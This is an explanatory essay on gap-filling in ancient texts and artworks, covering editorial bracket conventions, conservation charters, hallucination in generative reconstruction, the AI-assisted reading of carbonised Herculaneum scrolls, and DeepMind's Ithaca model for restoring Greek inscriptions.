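# AI Reconstruction of Damaged and Lost Artifacts: Where Restoration Ends and Fabrication Begins

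## How gaps are filled and marked by editors, conservators and models

Most objects that survive from the distant past are damaged. Stone breaks, papyrus tears, plaster falls off walls, and owners cut paintings down to fit new frames. Specialists call a gap in the original material a lacuna. "Restoration" means both a proposal for what filled the gap and the physical work of making a damaged object legible or whole. Generative models have recently begun to make such proposals too. These machine-learning systems learn the statistical patterns of a large collection of text, images or sound and then produce new material of the same kind. They suggest missing words in Greek inscriptions, fill holes in frescoes and rebuild lost parts of famous works, and their additions can look just like the surviving parts.

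Some restorations are based on a faint trace of the original. Others are conjectures, based only on reasoning or probability. A conjecture is acceptable in itself, but it becomes a fabrication when it is presented as surviving evidence or could easily be mistaken for it, even if nobody meant to deceive. Editors and conservators had rules for distinguishing conjecture from surviving evidence long before AI models were used for restoration.

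### Brackets and dots

A contract from the village of Theadelphia in Roman Egypt, written around AD 299, shows how editors of ancient texts do it. This is its first line in Trismegistos' *TM 13074*, an entry in a large database of ancient documents:

[συν]έ̣θεντο πρὸς ἀλλήλους [Αὐρήλιος] [Οὐενά]-

In Latin letters that is *[syn]ẹthento pros allēlous [Aurēlios] [Ouena]-*, "they agreed with one another, Aurelius Ouena-", and the man's name continues on the next line. In the first word, the letters *thento* survive on the papyrus. The dot under the *e* marks a doubtful letter, where some ink remains but only the context identifies it as an *e*. The square brackets around *syn* mark letters that are completely lost and that a modern editor supplied.

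These signs belong to the Leiden conventions, which papyrologists agreed on at a congress in Leiden in 1931 and editors of Greek and Latin inscriptions soon adopted. Round brackets enclose letters the editor adds to write out an abbreviation, and pointed brackets enclose letters the ancient writer left out by mistake. Dots or dashes inside square brackets mark a gap the editor has chosen not to fill. Digital editions record the same distinctions in machine-readable tags, usually following the EpiDoc scheme.

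In *Conventions in Editing* (1969), a booklet that tried to tidy up the system of editorial marks, the Harvard archaeologist Sterling Dow asked editors to judge each letter as if it stood alone when deciding whether to dot it. A round Greek letter whose middle has worn away could be a theta or an omicron, so it gets a dot even where the word leaves no doubt about which it was. Dow argued that editors should not decide for the reader which contexts are decisive, though he admitted that they often broke the rule.

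The editor of the contract felt free to supply *syn* because the same phrase, "as they agreed with one another", appears further down with the verb complete. The man's name, Ouenaphris, also survives lower down. Another gap can be filled by arithmetic. Ouenaphris is to work for thirty days at 240 drachmas a day, and he acknowledges payment of 1,200 drachmas plus a number of talents that is now lost. Thirty times 240 is 7,200, and a talent is 6,000 drachmas, so the missing word must be "one". His father's name occurs twice, as *Aki...ōs*, but the middle is missing both times, so the editor printed three dots in its place.

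### What may go inside the brackets

The Leiden conventions settled which sign to use for a restoration but not how sure an editor must be before using it. Dow describes two camps. One, which he names after the German epigrapher Johannes Kirchner, allows only certain restorations into the text and puts the rest in the commentary. The other, associated with Benjamin Meritt, lets an editor print any wording that fits the space and gives a possible sense, on the grounds that readers follow a continuous text more easily and the brackets keep them from being misled.

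Dow thought this protection was mostly imaginary, because most readers cannot repeat the research needed to tell whether a bracket holds a safe formula or a guess. His best example is an Athenian list of tribute payments for 443/2 BC. Its editors restored eighteen lines, both cities and sums, in which no letter or numeral survives. Dow accepted that those cities probably did pay, but he objected to restoring the sums, because they record real payments by thousands of people, and a drought, a storm or a quarrel could have changed any of them. He distinguished restoring a clerical formula such as "it was resolved", where an undetected mistake does little harm, from restoring a fact such as a payment, where the mistake ends up in histories of Athens.

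He proposed putting a small question mark inside the brackets for anything probable but not certain, and keeping mere guesses in the commentary. Some editors do use question marks. In InsAph's *Epigraphic conventions*, the key to an online edition of the inscriptions of Aphrodisias, a question mark shows that a restoration is tentative. Dow himself had felt the need for a warning. He once restored fourteen whole lines of a decree just to work out how tall the stone had been. A reviewer took him to be claiming certainty, and new fragments later showed that the restoration was two lines too long.

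The best-known case of the problem is a limestone block bearing the name of Pontius Pilate, found at Caesarea Maritima in 1961. Its left side and almost all of its last line are lost. The usual reading is now Géza Alföldy's, from *Pontius Pilatus und das Tiberieum von Caesarea Maritima* (1999), but the online collection Army of Roman Palestine still prints an older rival in *Pontius Pilate*. The left-hand column follows Caroline Barron's transcription in *Dedication by Pontius Pilate in Judea*.

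| Line | Letters on the stone | Alföldy | Army of Roman Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [---]S TIBERIEVM | [nauti]s Tiberieum | [dis Augusti]s Tiberieum |
| 2 | [----]NTIVS PILATVS | [Po]ntius Pilatus | [Po]ntius Pilatus |
| 3 | [-----]ECTVS IVDA[--]E | [praef]ectus Iudae[a]e | [praef]ectus Iudaea |
| 4 | [-----]E[-------] | [ref]e[cit] | [fecit d]e[dicavit] |

Nobody disputes the name and title in the middle lines, but the outer lines have been reconstructed in two ways. In one reading, Pilate restored a building for the sailors, which Alföldy took to be a harbour lighthouse. In the other, he dedicated a building to the deified members of the imperial house.

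Measuring helped Alföldy narrow the possible readings. The text was laid out symmetrically on a single block, so the first line has room for about five more letters, which fits *nauti* (five) better than *dis Augusti* (ten). In the last line he noticed an upright stroke beside the surviving accent mark, and of the Latin vowels that could carry such an accent, only E has an upright there. That rules out "adorned" (*ornavit*) but not "dedicated" or "made", which both contain a long *e*. The choice between those two and "restored" depends on what Alföldy thought the building was. The evidence on the stone therefore limits the possible readings but doesn't settle the wording. Yet *praefectus*, which is beyond doubt, is in the same brackets as the uncertain *nautis*.

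The marks also get lost as people copy them. Barron puts a question mark after *nautis*, but Epigraphic Database Heidelberg's *Building/dedicatory inscription from Caesarea Maritima* prints the word without one. Barron's own edition prints the *c* and *i* of *refecit* outside the brackets, as if they were on the stone, although her transcription beside it has only the E. The English translation on the Army of Roman Palestine page does not show that "to the divine Augustans" is mostly supplied.

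A supplied word can mislead scholars when it is reused elsewhere. Dow describes an Athenian name that a colleague had completed as "Erkhimenes" and entered in an index. To read a juror's ticket, Dow needed to know whether any Greek names began with *Erkh-*. He searched a series of reference books and found no such person. He then checked a paper impression of the original stone and found that the first editor had misread a letter, and that the name was almost certainly Alkimenes. Badian (1993), in *Alexander and Philippi*, found the same fault in a larger argument and called it "history from square brackets". Some historians held that Macedonian official texts before about 331 BC normally called the ruler "king". One of them, N. G. L. Hammond, restored "to the king" in a damaged inscription from Philippi, described the restoration as almost certain, and took it as confirmation of his theory.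 Badian objected that all the evidence for the theory came from inside brackets, though he did not say it was false.

### Filling an object

In *Problems of Presentation*, Mora, Mora and Philippot compare a repainted passage in a picture with a restored word in a text. An editor puts the restored word in a printed edition and leaves the damaged manuscript as it was. A picture has no separate edition, so the restorer has to work on the original. Mora, Mora and Philippot therefore want the new part to be recognisable as new but still fit into the picture as a whole.

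The Venice Charter sets the same two requirements for buildings. A congress of architects and conservation technicians drew it up in 1964, and the International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS) adopted it in 1965 (*Charte de Venise*, 1964, in French). Under Article 9, restoration is based on respect for original material and authentic documents and "must stop at the point where conjecture begins". Any unavoidable further work must be distinct from the old design and look like work of its own time. Under Article 12, replacements for missing parts should harmonise with the whole but remain distinguishable from the original, so that the restoration does not falsify the artistic or historical evidence.

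These rules go back to a nineteenth-century dispute over restoration. The French architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc held that restoring a building could mean bringing it to a complete state that had never existed at any one time. The English critic John Ruskin called restoration a lie from beginning to end, and wanted owners to look after old buildings so that they would never need it.

The charter also has a more direct Italian source. Paul Philippot, one of the three authors who compared pictures with texts, drafted its preface, and *Observations on Concepts in the Venice Charter* traces its ideas to the Italian conservation institute and its director, Cesare Brandi. Brandi took over the new Istituto Centrale del Restauro in Rome in 1938, aged thirty-two. Burnett (2010) describes the setting as politically charged because Mussolini's culture minister had created the institute. In his encyclopedia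 article *La restauración*, Brandi (1963) defined restoration as work that prolongs the life of a work of art and partly re-establishes the possibility of seeing and enjoying it. He also argued that a hole in a painting does more harm than the loss of paint alone, because the eye sees the hole as a shape in its own right and the picture recedes behind it. He held that a restorer may make the hole recede instead, provided this produces neither an artistic nor a historical forgery.

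For this, Brandi's institute adopted *tratteggio*, Italian for hatching. The restorer fills the loss with fine, closely spaced strokes of watercolour that merge into the surrounding colours from a normal distance, but up close anyone can see where they begin. The glossary entry on Palazzo Spinelli's *tratteggio* distinguishes two ways of choosing the colours. "Chromatic selection" uses pure colours to come close to the surrounding paint. "Chromatic abstraction" builds a more neutral tone from a base of three colours, and restorers use it where nothing shows what the lost passage looked like. It marks the loss without guessing its content, much as three dots in brackets do for the name of Ouenaphris's father.

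The method leaves much to the individual restorer. *Il trattamento della lacuna* (Sechi 2024), a paper from the same institute, still describes the aesthetic side of restoration as a field of subjectivity and creativity. The method also depends on the viewer standing close to the object. In a photograph of a whole wall, the strokes usually run together, as they do for a visitor across the room. Anyone who works from such a photograph, or trains a model on it, then has an image in which the infill and the old paint look like one surface.

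### What a model adds

Generative models fill gaps based on training rather than a theory. For text, developers hide letters in thousands of known documents and adjust the model until it predicts them well. Given a real gap, the model assigns a probability to each possible filling. For images, the common choice is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. In one widely used version, the program also applies the known damage to its current guess at each step, compares the result with what survives, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference.

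Some notation makes it clear how much this correction can do. Let *x* be the intact original, written as a long list of numbers, such as the brightness of every point in a fresco. Let *A* be the damage, which may delete some points or blur others together, and let *y* be what is left. Then

*y* = *Ax*

and getting back from *y* to *x* is what mathematicians call an inverse problem. (Real data also contain noise, which can be left out here.) Usually many different originals would have left the same remains. The pseudoinverse of *A*, written *A*⁺, goes backwards as far as the data allow, and it divides any original into two parts:

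*x* = *A*⁺*Ax* + (*I* − *A*⁺*A*)*x*

Here *I* is the operation that changes nothing. The first part equals *A*⁺*y*, so anyone who has the remains and knows the damage can calculate it. Applying the damage to the second part gives *Ax* − *AA*⁺*Ax*, which is zero because *AA*⁺*A* always equals *A*, so the second part does not affect *y*.

If the damage is a hole, the measured part of the image is the surviving paint and the free part is whatever was in the hole. A blurred image can be divided in the same way. Suppose two neighbouring points had brightness 2 and 8, and blurring has left only their average, 5. The measured part is then (5, 5) and the free part is (−3, +3). The pairs (0, 10), (5, 5) and (8, 2) would all have left the same average. A model that has learned to expect sharp edges will choose something like (1, 9) or (9, 1), which looks much better than flat grey, but nothing in the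 surviving data favours either.

A model chooses between possible fills using its prior, which is the set of probabilities it learned from its training data before it processed the damaged object. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an original given the remains is proportional to the probability of the remains given that original, multiplied by the original's prior probability. Two candidates that differ only in the part the remains leave undetermined would leave the same remains, so the first factor cancels when they are compared, leaving the ratio of their priors. The surviving paint still affects the choice, because the prior connects it with the hole. For example, a model trained on portraits will predict a second eye next to a painted one, but it learned that connection from other pictures.

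This split puts the question of whether something is restored or invented in technical terms, but it does not quite answer it, since a free part can still have only one sensible filling. The *syn* in the contract left no ink, but knowledge of Greek and the rest of the sheet are enough to determine it. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) defines a "feasible set" of all the realistic originals that could have produced the remains, and examines how far apart they are. This set has one member for *syn* and several for the first line of the Pilate stone.

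Iagaru and colleagues use the size of these sets to put limits on hallucination, which is plausible output that the evidence does not support. If a method's results are always realistic and always agree with the data, its false details cannot exceed a size that can be calculated from how the data arose. But any method will insert small false details if its answers vary too little, either when the noise in the data changes or when it reconstructs the same remains repeatedly. Some hallucination therefore comes from the problem itself, and a better model will not remove it.

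A separate experiment suggests that such details are hard to spot. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) degraded 1,450 brain scan images to imitate a weak scanner and planted false structures in the reconstructions. Some of these structures contradicted the degraded scan, while others were consistent with it but still wrong. Within the altered patches, the consistent ones fitted the degraded scan better than an ordinary reconstruction did (an error of 0.003 against 0.006), although they were almost twice as far from the true image (0.041 against 0.022). Two experts asked to tell the doctored images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance.

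Checking a reconstruction against the surviving data catches only the errors that contradict that data. Finding the others requires the true original or expert knowledge of what is possible. Kim and colleagues had the original scans, but someone filling a hole in a fresco usually has nothing comparable and has to rely on indirect signs such as uncertainty maps, which show how much a model's repeated fills disagree at each point.

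### One hundred gaps

Even when a model's probabilities are exactly right, editors can distort the record by always printing its most likely restoration. Suppose a name is missing from an inscription and the model gives Dionysios a probability of 0.5, Demetrios 0.3 and Diodoros 0.2. An editor who has to print one name should print Dionysios. But if the editor does this for 100 such inscriptions, about 50 of the restorations will be wrong. All 100 men will appear as Dionysios, when about 30 of them were really called Demetrios and 20 Diodoros.

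The editor could instead draw each name at random according to its probability. The totals would be roughly right, but only about 38 of the 100 restorations would be correct (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). No method that prints a single name in each gap gets both the individual gaps and the overall counts right.

The distortion grows if the restored names go back into the data. If someone adds the 100 restored names, without their brackets, to 100 undamaged inscriptions that have the three names in their true proportions, Dionysios accounts for 150 of the 200 names. A model trained on the combined set would give him a probability of 75%, and Diodoros only 10%. It would fill the next hundred gaps more confidently, even though it had no more evidence.

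Dow, who wrote his rules for human editors, reserved the question mark for a "definite probability". A name that is as likely to be wrong as right does not meet that standard. An editor following his rules would leave the gap in the text and put the name in the commentary with the two other candidates.

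## Reading a sealed Herculaneum scroll without guessing its words

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a villa at Herculaneum, near modern Naples, and turned the scrolls in its library to charcoal. Much of the ink is still there, but it is on layers of papyrus that nobody can separate without damaging them. A computer method that detects this surviving ink is therefore a way to read the text rather than restore it.

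Scholars cite the scrolls by inventory number, with the prefix PHerc. for "Herculaneum papyrus". *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports that 659 of these numbers refer to unopened material, and that at least 388 of those may hold substantial continuous text. In June 2026 the team announced that it had read one of them, PHerc. 1667, from end to end without opening it.

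The project grew out of the Vesuvius Challenge, a contest that the computer scientist Brent Seales founded in 2023 with Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The organisers publish X-ray scans of the scrolls and pay prizes to people who find text in them or improve the software. Most of the research team first joined as contestants, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026).

Balmer (2026) reported the result for Reuters in *Complete text of carbonised Herculaneum scroll unlocked for first time*. By "complete", the team means that papyrologists examined all the writing surface that survives. PHerc. 1667 is the core of a larger scroll. Attempts to open it in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s cut its diameter from 4.9 to 2 cm and its weight from 14 to about 6 grams. It is 8 cm high, where a full roll would measure 19 to 24 cm, so the upper part of every column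 is missing. The papyrologist Federica Nicolardi told the University of Kentucky that scholars had written the scroll off as completely unreadable after the 1980s attempt.

### From X-ray scan to flat page

The team scanned the scroll at the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in Grenoble, which produces very intense X-rays. The scan produced a three-dimensional image made of cubes, or voxels, each 2.4 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) across. Earlier X-ray studies of the papyri had used pixels of 46 to 47 µm.

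Fine detail matters because the ink and the charred papyrus are both mostly carbon and absorb X-rays almost equally. Ink usually doesn't show directly even in high-resolution scans, according to Henderson's *Virtually Unrolling the Herculaneum Papyri by Diffeomorphic Spiral Fitting* (2025). The physicists therefore relied on the slight shift in X-rays as they pass from one material to another, which appears some distance behind the scroll as differences in brightness along edges. More distance strengthens the effect, but the densely packed fibres also scatter the beam and blur the image. After a series of tests, the team put the detector 22 cm behind the scroll.

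Next, the team had to follow a single sheet of papyrus through the scan. A neural network marks the voxels that probably belong to the writing surface, and software grows a mesh, a net of small four-sided cells, through them. The network makes many mistakes. On test patches, its marks had a Dice score of only 0.31 against those of human annotators, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. Part of the gap arises because the annotators' own marks are approximate, and a small shift lowers the score a lot on so thin a surface. Still, people had to correct the mesh by hand, which took about 25 hours for each of the scroll's 31 wraps, or turns of the sheet, and roughly 775 hours in all.

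The worst error at this stage is a sheet switch, where the mesh leaves one layer and continues along the adjacent one. The flattened image would then join half a line from one turn of the scroll to half a line from another, which could produce a false sentence even if every letter is genuine.

Finally, software flattens the mesh with as little stretching as possible and copies the scan values from a thin slab around it, 65 layers deep. It records where each point on the flat image lies in the original scan, so a reader who doubts a letter can go back to that spot and check whether the mesh was on the right layer of papyrus.

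Angelotti and colleagues report a flattened mesh of 1,231 cm², which includes places where the papyrus is missing or too damaged to hold writing, and areas beyond its surviving edges. Within it, the papyrologists identified about 860 cm² of preserved writing surface, which holds the lower parts of 22 columns with up to twelve lines each. They could not decipher the traces of ink in one 33 cm² region, about 4% of the preserved surface.

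The 33 cm² figure understates how much is still unread. In the 25 June version of their paper, Angelotti and colleagues placed that area in the first three columns, so it doesn't include illegible lines elsewhere. In column 21, for example, the edition records only traces for three of the eleven lines.

### Finding ink without knowing Greek

To find the ink, the team trained another neural network, first on three fragments that earlier attempts to open scrolls had left exposed. Infrared photographs show the writing on these fragments clearly. The team lined up the photographs with X-ray scans of the same fragments, which gave it examples of what inked and blank papyrus look like in a scan. The network estimates how likely each point on a flattened surface is to contain ink. It detected some traces of ink in PHerc. 1667 before any training on that scroll.

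The main protection against invented letters is the small size of the network's input. The network receives one block of the scan at a time, 256 by 256 pixels or about 614 µm square, which is smaller than any letter the team detected. The Greek letter eta, for example, is two uprights joined by a bar. A block on the left upright contains nothing about the right one, so the network cannot infer the second upright from the first. The program then forms the whole letter by combining the estimates from many overlapping blocks. The team also did not train the network on words, transcriptions or letter names, so its prior concerns how ink looks in charred papyrus, not the Greek language.

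This protection has limits. In the June version, Angelotti and colleagues wrote that the small window "removes any risk" of predictions driven by knowledge of words, and they called inventing whole letters practically impossible. They softened both claims in the revised version, writing that the window limits the scope for such errors. The softer wording seems right, because a network trained on handwriting can still learn how wide a stroke usually is and that strokes tend to continue. It could therefore join two real traces across a crack or mistake a crack for a stroke, and one extra stroke is enough to turn one letter into another.

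The software also filled small holes in the mesh by continuing the surrounding surface, which the paper calls "inpainting". In image restoration, that word means filling a masked area with generated content, but here the software fills in only the position of the sheet. The brightness values still come from the scan, so if the papyrus is missing at that spot, the image shows a gap. A badly placed patch could pick up ink from the wrong layer, so the team allowed such repairs only where the course of the sheet was clear.

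### Nine readers and two versions

Nine papyrologists turned the images into a Greek text (the June version gives eight). They accepted a reading only if it met three conditions:

- The mesh lay tightly on the papyrus layer at that point.
- The shapes of the letters stayed the same across repeated images or runs of the network.
- Several readers endorsed the reading independently, or reached agreement on it.

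The second condition catches random errors but not systematic ones, since a network that mistakes a certain kind of crack for ink will do so on every run. The third has a similar weakness when all the readers look at the same enhanced picture, although they could also consult the flattened scan without the ink layer. The edition marks doubtful and lost letters with the usual Leiden dots and brackets. Angelotti and colleagues state that no AI tool read, interpreted or translated any of the Greek. (Researchers have separately asked language models to propose wording for the scroll's gaps, but the edition contains none of it.)

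The team presented its first transcription at a conference in Naples in late June and then revised it, partly in response to comments from other scholars. The differences between the two versions show which parts of the text were still uncertain after the ink became visible.

| Column | 25 June version | Revised version | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | an illegible letter, then *kna* | *tekna*, "offspring" | The editors read the *e* and supplied the *t* |
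| 16 | a gap, then *nēsin*, left untranslated | "by means of wisdom" | The editors filled a gap of seven letters |
| 16 | *ton*, three illegible letters, *on* | *to mikron*, "the small" | The editors read the traces differently |
| 21 | "being greatly wise and celebrated" | "being arrogant and feeling haughty" | Only the translation |

In the third row, the June editors had suggested *ton logon* in their notes, with a question mark. The suggestion was wrong, because the letter they had taken for an *n* is now read as an *m*. It had been plausible, since *logos* can mean reason or argument and would have suited a philosophical treatise very well. The editors had kept the guess out of the text, as Dow asked editors to do, so they could correct it without leaving a false word in the record.

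The second row is an ordinary restoration, made by editors who know Greek, and the ink network had no part in it. The Greek text correctly puts most of the phrase in brackets, as *di[a tēn phro]nēsin*. The restoration is a good one, because the word for wisdom, *phronēsis*, appears whole in columns 17 and 19. But the English translation gives "by means of wisdom" without brackets, so a reader who has only the English can't tell that the editors supplied most of the phrase.

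Ambiguous wording, rather than any change in the ink, explains the last row. The same surviving words can describe people who are wise and honoured or people who are puffed up, and the text around them is too broken to show which is meant.

### Training on its own predictions

A network trained only on three fragments found too little ink in PHerc. 1667 to make it readable, so the team adapted the network with a method called pseudo-labelling. The network runs over the scroll, and an expert picks out places where it seems to have found ink and refines the result. These refined predictions become training examples, or pseudo-labels, for the next round. The retrained network finds more ink, which provides more examples. The team repeated this five times, using three columns of text.

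This resembles the loop in which restored names go back into the data and make a model more confident without new evidence. If the network marks a crack as a faint stroke and the expert accepts it, the network learns in the next round to treat similar cracks as ink. It then marks them elsewhere in the scroll, and some of those marks may become labels too.

The labelled columns pose a different problem. If the expert recognises half of a theta and draws in the rest, the network can memorise the finished letter at that place and later print it as though it had detected it. The small window doesn't prevent this, because a network can memorise a letter in pieces. Knowledge of Greek would then have entered the image through the labels, even though the network has none. Angelotti and colleagues describe their labels as conservative, and they used a training method that discourages the network from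 assigning full certainty to any label. But they do not name the three columns or say whether the final images of those columns came from a network trained on them.

They did run a test on a column that the networks never trained on. They trained five separate networks, one on the labels from each of the five rounds, all from one column. Each network started from the same point and trained for the same number of steps. The first had 3,396 small training blocks and the fifth had 33,061. When they ran all five on a second column, more text became visible with each larger set of labels. Angelotti and colleagues reported in June that the gains levelled off at about the fifth round.

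This is decent evidence that the labels marked something real. If they had mostly marked cracks, a network trained on them would have found cracks in the second column, and those would be unlikely to form Greek letters in straight rows. The networks also couldn't have memorized the letters, since they had no labels from that column.

The test can't provide an error rate because nobody has a reference for where the ink is in the second column. The team judged the images by eye, and someone looking for letters will notice when a new one appears but may not notice a false stroke on a letter that still looks plausible. The team also trained the five networks only on blocks with at least some labelled ink, never on a completely blank block, which could make them too likely to predict ink on empty papyrus. Counting the correct and false letters in the second column would settle the matter, but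 it would require a scroll in which the ink can be seen by some other means.

### Ink that people can see

PHerc. Paris. 4, which belongs to the Institut de France, is such a scroll, and it produced the first long passages that anyone read from a closed Herculaneum roll. Youssef Nader, Luke Farritor and Julian Schilliger won the contest's $700,000 first prize for them in 2023. Their network used a coarser scan, with 7.91 µm pixels, and went through many rounds of labelling. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *Multiple scrolls now show Greek letters*, early networks found only a handful of letters, and getting from there to the prize-winning text took "a great deal of iterative labeling". The 2023 reading is therefore a good test of whether repeated labelling misleads a network.

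When the team scanned this scroll again at 2.4 µm, the ink appeared in the raw images as bright deposits on the papyrus, about 10 to 20 µm thick, which a person can see without an ink network. The team trained a new network to mark these deposits in three dimensions and projected the result onto the flattened page, where it matched the text from 2023. The Vesuvius Challenge called the match "one-to-one" in its announcement, though the paper shows it in pictures and gives no letter count.

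The new network drew partly on the old work. An expert clicked on 256 small patches of visible ink, and the program looked for places that resembled them. But the team also ruled out false matches with an earlier network, which had learned partly from labels drawn on flattened images of eight papyri, including Paris. 4. If some of those labels contained the 2023 letters, the agreement is less surprising. In June the team called the comparison "independent validation", but the revised paper no longer calls it independent. The best evidence is the bright deposits in the scan, which don't depend on any network's output.

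So the 2023 reading of Paris. 4 was real, and repeated labelling did not fill it with invented text. This supports the method but doesn't confirm any letter in PHerc. 1667. The ink in Paris. 4 stands out from the papyrus, while the ink in PHerc. 1667 was too faint to mark in this way, and a network's learned patterns affect its output most when the ink is faint. The two readings also came from different networks. In June, Angelotti and colleagues claimed only that the check holds for at least one scanning set-up and one state of ink.

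Some evidence suggests that ink looks similar across scrolls. In spring 2026, Vesuvius Challenge's *We are cooking* reported that an automated research agent had nearly doubled a network's Dice score on PHerc. 1667 while training it only on another scroll, PHerc. 139. But nobody can photograph the ink inside PHerc. 1667, so the reference labels for that score had to come from earlier work on the scan. A higher score means that the network's output matches those labels more closely, but the labels may contain the same mistakes as the output.

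At the end of PHerc. 139, the team found the scroll's title, which it reads as *Phi[lod]ēmou Peri theōn Ē*, "Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8". Philodemus was an Epicurean philosopher whose works fill much of the library. The three letters in brackets are safe, since no other name is as likely there. The book number is harder to confirm because it is a single letter, eta, which the Greeks used for 8. The discovery that *On Gods* had at least eight books depends on that letter, as scholars had securely identified only the first under that title. The predicted strokes are broad, rounded and broken in places, and Angelotti and colleagues treat them as approximate guides to where the ink is. Neighbouring letters help to identify a damaged letter inside a word, but a numeral has none, much like the lost payments that Dow did not want editors to restore. The line drawn above the letter supports reading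 it as a number but doesn't show which one.

### Results since June 2026

The night before the announcement, the team also finished unwrapping about 140 columns of PHerc. Paris. 4 from the new scan, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *A New $1M Grand Prize for 2027*. The team also showed the lower 70% of PHerc. 172, a scroll in Oxford whose title researchers had read in 2025 as Philodemus's *On Vices*, Book 1. Friedman then announced a million dollars in prizes for reading another whole scroll with at most eight hours of human work, about a hundredth of what PHerc. 1667 took.

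The rules for the new prizes address several weaknesses of the June result. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes* warns that a larger input window makes it easier for a network to invent plausible letters. Entrants may not use a network's output for any region it trained on. They must test their method on material where the true position of the ink is known, and publish the labels and networks from every round of pseudo-labelling. For the main prize, a letter counts only if a reader can identify it without help from the surrounding words. Entrants for the smaller prizes must also mark the lines of writing, which normally run parallel to the horizontal fibres of the papyrus. This is a useful check because a network that detects only ink is unlikely to line up false letters with the fibres, unless it has mistaken the fibres for strokes.

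Paris. 4 provides a different sort of check. Researchers know roughly what its title should look like and where to expect it, but they have found no detectable ink there, and the networks have not produced a title.

Contestants have since found the first letters in five more scrolls or parts of scrolls. Vesuvius Challenge lists PHerc. 343 and 306B in October 2026 and PHerc. 211, 846A and 846B in November. To win, an entrant had to show ten legible letters within 4 cm². The finds are short. In 846A, Jeff Chen and David Chen found "of this man", with the last two letters in brackets. In 846B, Brian Koenders found a word that is "presumably" *hapanta*, "all things together". In PHerc. 211, Priyank Aranke found words that are "possibly" "and to the difference".

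A single stroke settled a disputed reading during the judging of PHerc. 306B. Henderson and Nicolardi (2026), in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years*, describe 25 submissions for this scroll, several of which showed seven, eight or nine letters in the same spot. For almost a month the papyrologists had the sequence *todiauto* but could not agree whether a mu, a nu, or an alpha and an iota came next, since these look much alike in this kind of handwriting. Then Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill submitted the first image to show a diagonal stroke there. It matched the middle stroke of the alpha earlier in the line, and the papyrologists agreed on *ai*.

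Choosing the clearest of many images is risky because a false stroke in the right place would also have produced a winning entry. Agreement between entries is weaker evidence than it seems, because by October most contestants for these prizes were using versions of the same ink network. However, the papyrologists had refused to choose between the readings while the stroke was missing, and they could compare the stroke's shape with a letter they had already accepted.

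With *ai* in place, Bodill suggested the phrase *to di' hauto haireton*, "that which is in itself desirable". Henderson and Nicolardi find it very plausible, because similar wording occurs in Aristotle, Sextus Empiricus and Philodemus's own *On Anger*. They print dots under the *r*, *e*, *t* and *n* of *haireton*, where the ink is uncertain and the reading depends partly on the phrase.

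## Predicting missing words in Greek and Latin inscriptions

The Herculaneum team tried to keep knowledge of Greek out of its ink network so that the network could not supply words. Models for damaged inscriptions depend on that kind of knowledge. Where the surface of a stone has broken away, a scan cannot recover the letters, so a model can only propose them from the surrounding words and thousands of similar texts. Many of these conjectures are right, but it is hard to know which ones.

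The AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, built the best-known models with historians from several universities. Pythia (2019) was the first deep neural network for restoring ancient texts. Ithaca, which replaced it for Greek in 2022, also estimates an inscription's date and place of origin. Aeneas followed for Latin in July 2025. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) announced a new version of Ithaca based on the design of Aeneas.

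### How Ithaca fills a gap

Ithaca was trained on the Packard Humanities Institute's digital collection of Greek inscriptions. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) reports that cleaning reduced 178,551 transcriptions to 78,608 usable ones, dating from the seventh century BC to the fifth century AD. The researchers set aside every inscription whose catalogue number ends in 3 or 4 to test and tune the model.

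During training, the program takes a stretch of 50 to 768 characters from an inscription and hides up to half of it, in runs that average about ten characters. It also drops whole words and shuffles sentences at random, because real damage follows no pattern. The network receives each text both as letters and as words, with a placeholder for any word that is broken or very rare.

To restore a real gap, the user enters the surviving text with one hyphen for each missing character, and the network gives every letter a probability at every position. Choosing the likeliest letter at each position separately could produce nonsense. If the gap might hold *boulē* ("council") or *dēmos* ("people"), which both have five letters in Greek, the result could join the start of one to the end of the other. Trying every combination is impractical, since 24 letters and a space can fill a ten-character gap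 in about 95 trillion ways. Ithaca instead uses beam search, which keeps only the 100 best partial answers at each step. It starts with the position where the network is most certain and works towards the least certain. The user sees the twenty best fillings, ranked by probability.

Assael and colleagues give an example from an Athenian decree with six characters hidden. The first proposal, *symmachia* ("alliance"), was correct. Lower-ranked proposals included *ekklēsia* ("assembly") and *proxenia*, a formal tie between a state and a foreigner. All three words are typical of Athenian decrees, so even the wrong proposals would seem plausible.

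The order of the list is more informative than the percentages beside it. Assael and colleagues trained the network with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the right letter at about 90% instead of 100% and spreads the rest over the alphabet. This helps when the set of training texts is small, but it also lowers the probability of a long restoration, because the probabilities of its letters are multiplied together. If the network met its target exactly on ten letters of a formula that any specialist would supply without hesitation, it would give each letter a probability of about 0.904, and all ten together only 0.904¹⁰, or 36%.

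The number of hyphens is often a guess. Greek stonecutters usually left no spaces between words, but Ithaca counts spaces as characters. Zunino and Mignosa (2025) point out in *Epigrafia greca e intelligenza artificiale* that users must therefore decide how many words a long gap held before they ask what the words were. The count is most reliable in inscriptions that Greek masons cut on a regular grid, with each letter directly under the one above, because elsewhere the width of letters varies. *Apollo Restore* (2026), a paper on a rival model, notes that Ithaca's interface accepts gaps of at most 20 characters.

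Ithaca also produces saliency maps, which colour the parts of the input that most affected a prediction. In one inscription about the Athenian expedition to Sicily, the map for the date highlighted the word for "generals" and the name Nikias, a leading commander of the expedition. Ithaca's date of 413 BC agreed with the one historians had proposed. Such a map helps a historian spot a prediction that depends on an irrelevant word, but it doesn't show that the network drew the right conclusion from a relevant one.

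### Twenty guesses and one judge

To measure accuracy, Assael and colleagues hid one to ten characters of known text and compared each prediction with the original. The character error rate is the number of single-letter changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the prediction, divided by the length of the gap.

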